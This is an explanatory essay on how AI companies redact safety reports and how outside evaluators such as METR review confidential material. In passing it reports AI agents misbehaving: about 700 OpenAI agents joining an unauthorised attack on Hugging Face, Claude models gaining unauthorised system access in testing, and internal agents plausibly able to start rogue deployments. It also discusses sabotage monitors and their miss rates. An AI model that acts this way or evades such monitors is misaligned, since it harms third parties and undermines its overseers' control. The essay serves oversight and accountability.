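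The companies that publish most may not be the safest. Smith gives a reason, based on the model in which outsiders are unsure whether a firm has a result. Some researchers have argued that more profitable firms disclose more, but the model doesn't predict this if everyone already knows which firms are profitable. Investors expect more from those firms, so a result has to be better before it is worth announcing.

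Companies can also publish the same share of their results and differ in safety. Suppose everyone knows that Tarn's score is somewhere between 50 and 100, and that there is an even chance it has no result. Tarn will publish only scores above about 71, which is 59% of the results it gets. A company with the same chance of having no result, but whose score could be anything from 0 to 100, will publish scores above 41, which is also 59%. Ranking the two companies by how often they publish would make them equal, although Tarn is on average 25 points safer.

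## Safety reports published with parts removed

Redaction means removing specific information from a document before publication. When a company blacks out a figure in a safety report, readers can still tell that the figure exists, so they know the company ran the test. Many companies that say nothing about a test are protected because readers can't tell whether they ran it.

A safety report is an argument in which test results and other evidence support small claims about a model, and those claims support a verdict about risk. Readers can still follow the reasoning if a company removes only evidence, and they can see which steps they have to take on trust. But when a whole claim is removed, they may not know what the verdict depends on.

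### One sentence published three ways

Suppose Tarn has a program that monitors its AI model for sabotage, such as slipping a hidden flaw into the company's code. To test the program, staff plant 100 acts of sabotage among ordinary work, and the monitor catches 83. Tarn could publish the result in any of these forms:

| Form | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Whole | The monitor caught 83 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. |
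| Range | The monitor caught between 70% and 90% of planted acts of sabotage. |
| Blacked out | The monitor caught [removed for public safety] of planted acts of sabotage. |

A reader of the full sentence can work out that the monitor misses about one act of sabotage in six. If a model attempted sabotage three times, and each attempt had the same independent chance of going undetected, all three would succeed about one time in 200. A reader who has only the range can place that figure no more precisely than between one time in 1,000 and one in 37. Either version is enough for someone who thinks a monitor should catch 95% of sabotage to reject Tarn's, but someone who would accept 80% needs the exact figure.

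The reader loses less information from the range than it seems, because 100 trials can't settle the true rate very precisely. A result of 83 is consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 89%. But Tarn should still give the number of trials and choose its ranges before it runs the test. If it chose them afterwards, it could print "between 80% and 100%", which is equally true but makes the result look much better.

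If Tarn blacks out the figure for how many acts the monitor missed, the reader knows that Tarn ran the test but not how it went. The stated reason helps a little, since public safety is a good reason to hide *which* acts the monitor missed but a poor reason to hide how many. The rest of the report matters more, because it shows how much Tarn's conclusion depends on the figure. The omission matters little if Tarn argues that its model isn't capable of serious sabotage, but if Tarn argues that the monitor would catch any sabotage, the reader has to accept that conclusion without the evidence for it. An outside reviewer who has seen the figure could say that it supports Tarn's conclusion, but the reader would then be relying on the reviewer's idea of a good enough monitor.

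### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists four grounds for removing material from the public version of a risk report: complying with the law, protecting intellectual property, protecting public safety and protecting people's privacy. The legal ground covers contracts with other companies, so Anthropic can create a legal reason for secrecy by signing one. Intellectual property includes any "confidential business information". Anthropic also says its reasons are not limited to these four.

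When Anthropic redacts part of a report, it promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. The contents list of its published February 2026 report has an entry reading only "[Appendix redacted]", between a page on protection levels and a section on guarding model weights, so readers can guess the appendix's subject without knowing how important it is.

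Outside reviewers see nearly everything, because Anthropic may withhold material from them only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They judge the report's argument and say whether they accept the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything removed bears on their own disagreements with the report. They must keep confidential details to themselves but are otherwise free to criticise Anthropic, including for how it behaved during the review.

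Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". A model passes the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also passes if AI progress has doubled in speed, the doubling plausibly comes from automating research, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

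Anthropic can therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a less capable model, or a lightly redacted report on a very capable one, without any outside review. Anthropic itself also decides whether a model has passed the threshold. Its chief executive, its board, the officer in charge of the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review whether or not the two conditions hold.

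Anthropic's other safeguard is its staff, who can complain if they think the public version hides too much. In July the company narrowed the group that must be shown the unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some material was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a bad redaction.

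### Reviews of the sabotage reports

Anthropic tried this kind of review before version 3 existed. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would help people misuse the models or would reveal commercial secrets with too little benefit to the public. It showed the full text to METR, a non-profit evaluator, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

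METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company released in February 2026. Anthropic had removed five passages from the report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned Anthropic's own security. It judged that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR also agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible.

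The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR learned more by asking Anthropic over two dozen questions. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic also said that a published test of how well the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had flaws that probably made the model look more capable than it was. This slightly reassured METR about the model but also made it slightly worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

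Neither fact was marked as redacted, because Anthropic's staff had never put them in the report. A rule about redaction applies only to text that is written and later removed. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included what it disclosed in private, so readers can learn little about omissions of this kind from even a favourable review of the redactions.

### The February report on automated research

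METR's next review shows the same difficulty more clearly. In one section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section, but the argument relied mostly on internal evidence that the report only summarised.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring, and then reported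 that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A reader of the public report could not have known this. METR also objected that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

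In May 2026, METR (2026) said it did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and months of public use gave no sign that the model could automate a field of research. It expected Anthropic to make a small correction to the account of the survey, so that the missing answer would no longer count as a "no". METR published a second version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drops two objections on that assumption. The second version keeps METR's complaints about the design of the survey and the logic of the argument, as well as its verdict on the evidence.

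Some gaps are hidden from reviewers too, because the company overlooked something rather than redacting it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the February report overlooked the platforms on which about 50,000 contractors were using Anthropic's models without the usual filters against biological weapons. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low.

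### The August report and the dispute over speed

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, neither of them required. Anthropic had not concluded that its models were past the threshold, and The Next Web noted at the time of publication that the trust had not asked for an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

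Anthropic also had a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and review the draft. The review criticised the company for entirely removing one incident, which the model ranked among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and suggested publishing a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A review by the company's own model is hardly independent, but readers now know that one of the redactions covers an important incident.

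METR's second review, published in November, again concerned automated research. For this review, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data as well as the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions, which differed in emphasis. In public, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

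The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. The difference matters because a doubling of progress is part of the company's test for dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

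Anthropic removed far more from the document that METR published alongside this review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the increase comes from AI. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this in a redaction summary statement, in which an evaluator says whether anything important to its conclusions was removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

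Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

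This is a good reason to hide how Anthropic speeds up its research, but a much weaker reason to hide how large the company thinks the speedup is, since a rival can't copy a number. Seeing the number might make a rival try harder, but Anthropic still let METR publish an estimate of about a twofold speedup. The public therefore has this estimate without most of the information needed to check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic about runaway AI progress who thought the assessment was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is much more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

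thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra also thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If Anthropic agreed, any significantly redacted risk report on those models would need a full outside review. But the rule depends on what Anthropic concludes, so METR's opinion doesn't trigger it. The heavy redactions in METR's assessment didn't trigger it either, because "significantly redacted" covers only the company's own risk reports. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy.

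When version 3 came out, GovAI judged that the system still relied largely on self-reporting. The reviews since then have helped, and METR has twice disclosed something that readers of Anthropic's report would have missed. But Anthropic still writes the reports, decides when review is required, and picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

### What version 3 gave up

The revision that introduced these publishing rules also loosened other promises. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3 contains no such unconditional promise. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company who works on AI policy, said Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He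 gave this as one reason he doubts that the company still lives up to its reputation.

In the policy, Anthropic answers that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it with similar arguments. Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It says it will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it will at least match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all frontier competitors are being careful.

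thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a reply to Calvin from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He gave his own list of things the company had done at a cost to itself, including supporting SB 53, delaying a model and publishing extensive reports. He added that a suspicious person could find an ulterior motive for any of them.

The argument about racing is serious, and there is another argument for the change. If admitting a danger forces a company to stop work, the people who write its risk assessments have a strong reason not to admit it. Under version 3 they can be franker. But Anthropic has replaced a promise about what it will do with a promise about what it will reveal, so each redaction now withholds part of what the public got in return.

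### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent rules are in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of severe risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model. It allowed itself to redact or summarise these where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. It did not promise to mark each redaction or to ask an outsider whether the redactions were fair. Employees could request a summary of the test results, with limits on very sensitive information.

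The disclosure terms in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly cover what the company tells governments. If a model reaches one of the company's critical levels of ability and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards don't address, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities, subject to confidentiality. It publishes model cards for the public, and with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 it also published a separate report on its tests under the framework.

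Both companies have let METR examine confidential material for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment with Anthropic and Meta that includes a redaction summary statement covering all four. In their own documents, though, they mostly summarise. A summary looks complete because it doesn't mark what was left out. Readers who count redactions may therefore think a company that marks its omissions is more secretive than one that left out the same facts without saying so.

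### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish if this is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

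The duty to keep the original is useful because investigators could later compare it with the published version if a company cut an alarming test result and called it a trade secret. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company might break this rule by removing even a genuine trade secret if the cut made the remaining text misleading, although a court would have to decide that.

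SB 53 doesn't require a developer to show the unredacted document to the state or to an outside reviewer. Large developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The legal definition of a trade secret is so broad that a developer could defend many redactions on that ground alone.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to disclose much more to the regulator than to the public. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must give their full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, within five business days of adopting it. They must normally also provide a report on each model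 by the time they put it on the market, and can redact that report only where national security law requires it. Officials must keep what they receive confidential.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a model report must still describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level. The AI Office would read that Tarn's monitor caught 83 of 100 acts of sabotage, while the public might read only that Tarn monitors its model and considers the monitor effective. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

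New York nearly adopted a mixture of the two approaches. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol. It would also have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division demand a copy with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law largely follows SB 53, including on what developers may redact, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

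## Outside evaluators who see confidential information

An AI company can show information it won't publish to an outside evaluator, who agrees to keep it secret, studies it, and tells the public what they conclude. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

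When an outside evaluator reviews a company's confidential information, the public has to rely on the evaluator's word instead of the company's. The evaluator must be able to keep secrets, or companies will show it very little. It must also be free to publish unfavourable findings, because readers can't trust its praise if it wasn't allowed to criticise.

Even an honest evaluator with full access can be wrong. Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Mallen says it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings.

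Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because, unlike a bank, an AI company can choose its examiners and dismiss them.

### How METR guards what it learns

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know what it can do, when the tests will take place and which company made it. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing software that other staff can't open.

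New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room or a forecast on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR has no access to a model can reveal information. If an employee truthfully says so about three companies' models and declines to answer about a fourth's, the listener can infer that METR has access to the fourth.

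METR also requires its staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information. They may, for example, point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But they shouldn't say, outside official statements, that no company has a model close to some level of ability. The people best placed to correct a mistaken belief about AI may therefore be unable to do so, and outsiders can't infer anything from their silence.

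Evaluators that hold confidential information also attract thieves. METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, somebody found a badly secured program that a researcher had put online and stole a key to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 in computing credits that a developer had given METR. In May, while hackers were probing METR's systems, a bug made some unpublished data accessible, including sensitive models' output that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it. METR has since hired a head of security.

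As far as METR knows, neither incident exposed a trade secret. But both give companies a legitimate reason to limit what they share, since each new evaluator is another possible source of leaks.

### What a redaction summary statement asserts

METR opens its reports on confidential material with a redaction summary statement. In a clean statement, METR asserts that, apart from any redactions the report mentions, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The company may still have removed a great deal that METR considered unimportant, and METR acknowledges that judgements of importance are subjective. In its pilot assessment of four companies, redactions removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, but METR still issued a clean statement.

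The statement also covers only what the evaluator saw. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company, shows an evaluator 900 of its 1,000 test transcripts and removes nothing from the evaluator's report. The evaluator can truthfully issue a clean statement even if the other 100 transcripts contain all the worst behaviour. To spot such a gap, readers need to know what the evaluator asked for and what it received.

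Still, the statement gives an evaluator some power. A company that removes an important finding can't get an unqualified statement, and a qualified one on the first page encourages journalists to ask what is missing. One of Anthropic's co-founders had to defend the company's redactions in public after METR qualified its statement on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### METR's pilot with four companies

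The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and concerned AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their secrets METR could reveal, it wrote the public report.

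METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to detect or stop. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although some earlier arrangements had required METR to get approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

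The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and they could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before they approved the use of that information. The report names the four companies that stayed, but readers can't tell whether another joined and left. If METR offers the same terms again, a company that dislikes its private report can drop out and look the same as one that never took part.

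METR says its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot, including these terms, and smaller decisions such as how strongly to resist a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot a large improvement on earlier evaluations, though it says the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

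Even after these admissions, readers have good reason to believe METR's conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible, since no company would have pressed METR to say so. They have much less reason to assume that a company METR didn't criticise had done nothing wrong. The lack of comparisons also gives companies less incentive to compete on safety, because a company that is more careful than its rivals gets no credit for it.

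### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

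OpenAI had planned to host the researchers for two days. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set. In all, they had six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

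That was far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and they warned that the AI was often unreliable. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of a project was an agent's name. A report written after the first two days would probably have contained that mistake, and few people outside OpenAI could have corrected it.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers answered seven specific questions. The scope left out earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated the attack, and what it planned to change. The researchers couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. As a result, the report describes what the agents did but doesn't address whether OpenAI had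 been careless, a question the public has at least as much reason to ask.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms. Because the investigation relied on internal records, OpenAI could have removed nearly every finding. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report acknowledged. The private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

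This limit probably did little to protect OpenAI. A hundred short passages would hardly help a rival, unless a few of them revealed something about OpenAI's methods. Readers lost some evidence, because an agent's exact words are a better guide to what it was trying to do than someone else's summary.

The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they admit that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They still stand by their claims about the questions in scope, and they praise OpenAI for answering their questions and providing more data on request.

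The published findings support them, since it must have been unwelcome for OpenAI to disclose that hundreds of its agents had joined an attack. But they worry about discouraging developers, and a company risks more by letting anyone investigate when the incident is worse. Investigators may therefore feel they have to be gentler about more serious incidents.

Anthropic has had incidents of its own. In July it reported three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review these incidents independently too.

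### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to introduce embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal material. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

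Evaluators and academics quickly spelled out what they thought these promises should mean. More than 100 of them signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise and views, and lets them say where they disagree.
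- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property and public safety, and only within a time limit.
- The company doesn't retaliate, for instance by suing, and an evaluator's funding survives an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

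The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and people who work for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit if companies accepted the conditions.

On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises that President Trump called "morally binding". One promise was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord did not specify how the evaluations should work, so a company could arguably keep this promise by hiring a consultancy for a week.

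Two weeks later, Reuters reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that let a company stop its evaluators from publishing confidential information.

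Anthropic replied that the report did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

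Neither reply settles the matter, because Anthropic conceded that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's right to redact could give it similar control if it calls enough of the evidence confidential. The fear of leaks is reasonable, and a ban on working for two companies at once would address it without affecting what evaluators write. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a strict ban could leave some companies without a good one.

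Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. This is evidence against premise 1, that the two overlap little, although it comes from one unnamed source. The argument over Anthropic's research speed is a clear example of this overlap, because the causes of the speedup were both the best evidence about it and the information rivals most wanted.

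OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which documents exist, because they can't ask to see a document they don't know about.

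### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models as the exceptions. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

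These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, and they come close to the letter's conditions on access and publication. The main difference is that they exempt architecture, which the letter's conditions would not. Architecture could matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the chain of thought would be a poorer guide to what the model was planning. Anthropic could tell METR whether its models work like this, but METR would have to trust the answer.

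OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

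The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so it is more like a contractor than an auditor.

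thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argued that they fell well short of Sam Altman's promise, made on 12 September, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise. Nathan Calvin, who has criticised Anthropic too, called the projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

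Short projects can find problems. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test at OpenAI. But a monitoring system is a fairly well-defined target. To find out whether a company usually follows its rules, an evaluator has to watch it for longer, including when staff are not preparing for a visit.

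### Who controls the evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who sets the scope, who grants access and who approves the text.

| | METR's pilot | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Faculty at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Four companies agreed to work with METR | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Payment | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors | Anthropic |
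| Scope | METR, after discussions with the companies | OpenAI | Anthropic says METR controls its methods and criteria | Broad aims announced |
| Access | Internal models and raw chains of thought | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days | Similar to an employee's, with three exceptions | Details unsettled in September |
| Control of the text | Companies could remove their own secrets | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators |

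Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator.

In every case the company could choose its evaluators, which can mislead the public even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose Tarn can invite any of five competent evaluators who, given the same evidence, would put the chance that its model causes serious harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. If Tarn knows how they tend to judge and invites the one who would say 1%, the public gets a sincere estimate that is a third of the median. A clean redaction summary statement wouldn't reveal this, because Tarn didn't remove anything. The letter's condition about embedding several evaluators would help, and so would letting a regulator choose the evaluator.

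Money matters less for METR than it might for others. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does accept free computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. It could have bought those credits with less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026, but it could not have bought an invitation to investigate. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

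Faculty's position is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The joint group conflicts with the letter's condition about other commercial ties. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it might also lose a valuable partner if it published a harsh report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

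Donors can influence an evaluator too. METR's mission is partly to warn people that they could lose control of AI, and many of its donors presumably share that concern, so METR could exaggerate risks as well as be too lenient with companies. There is some evidence that METR can criticise a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR publicly judged that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

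### Graded access and standard disclosure

Anthropic plans to give evaluators access in three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise. Those in the third tier also get access like an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic announced the scheme.

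A company can't know in advance whether a new evaluator will protect its secrets, so it is sensible to limit the possible damage by sharing little at first. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators move up a tier, so a new evaluator has a reason to write a favorable first report, and the public may never see an unfavorable one. Anthropic could fix part of this problem by letting first-tier evaluators announce that it had refused them permission to publish, much as Apollo can announce that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

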